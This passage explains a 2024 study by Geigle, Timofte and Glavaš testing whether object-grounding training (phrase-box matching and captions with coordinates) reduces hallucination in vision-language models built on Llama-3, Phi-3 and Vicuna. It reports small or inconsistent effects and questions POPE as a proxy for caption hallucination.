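Another possible remedy is object grounding, which means training the VLM to connect its words with places in the photo. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) tested this in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* They trained versions of three language models, Llama-3, Phi-3 and Vicuna, with and without two grounding tasks. In one task, the model matched phrases with boxes in the image. In the other, it wrote captions that included the coordinates of the objects they mentioned.

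Neither task made much difference to hallucination in ordinary captions. With both tasks, the share of mentioned objects that were absent went from 3.8% to 3.6% for Llama-3, from 3.3% to 3.7% for Phi-3, and stayed at about 3.6–3.7% for Vicuna. Hallucination was far more common on Objects365, a collection with more kinds of object that the models had not seen in training, and grounding again had little consistent effect.

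Better answers to yes-or-no questions did not reliably lead to better captions. Training Llama-3 to match phrases with boxes raised its accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 75.8% to 79.9%, but the share of absent objects in its captions stayed at 3.8%. Geigle and colleagues consider POPE an untested substitute for measuring hallucination in open descriptions. The same concern applies to RelCheck, which Patil and colleagues evaluated almost entirely on yes-or-no questions.

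Asking the trained models to include boxes while writing a caption reduced hallucination slightly in some cases. It also lowered the share of annotated COCO objects that the captions mentioned by about 5 to 8 percentage points. Some captions with boxes still contained errors. One model drew a box for a woman who was not in the picture, and another box labelled "elephant" contained a rhinoceros. The models were trained on less data than many published VLMs, so Geigle and colleagues could not rule out that grounding helps at a larger scale.
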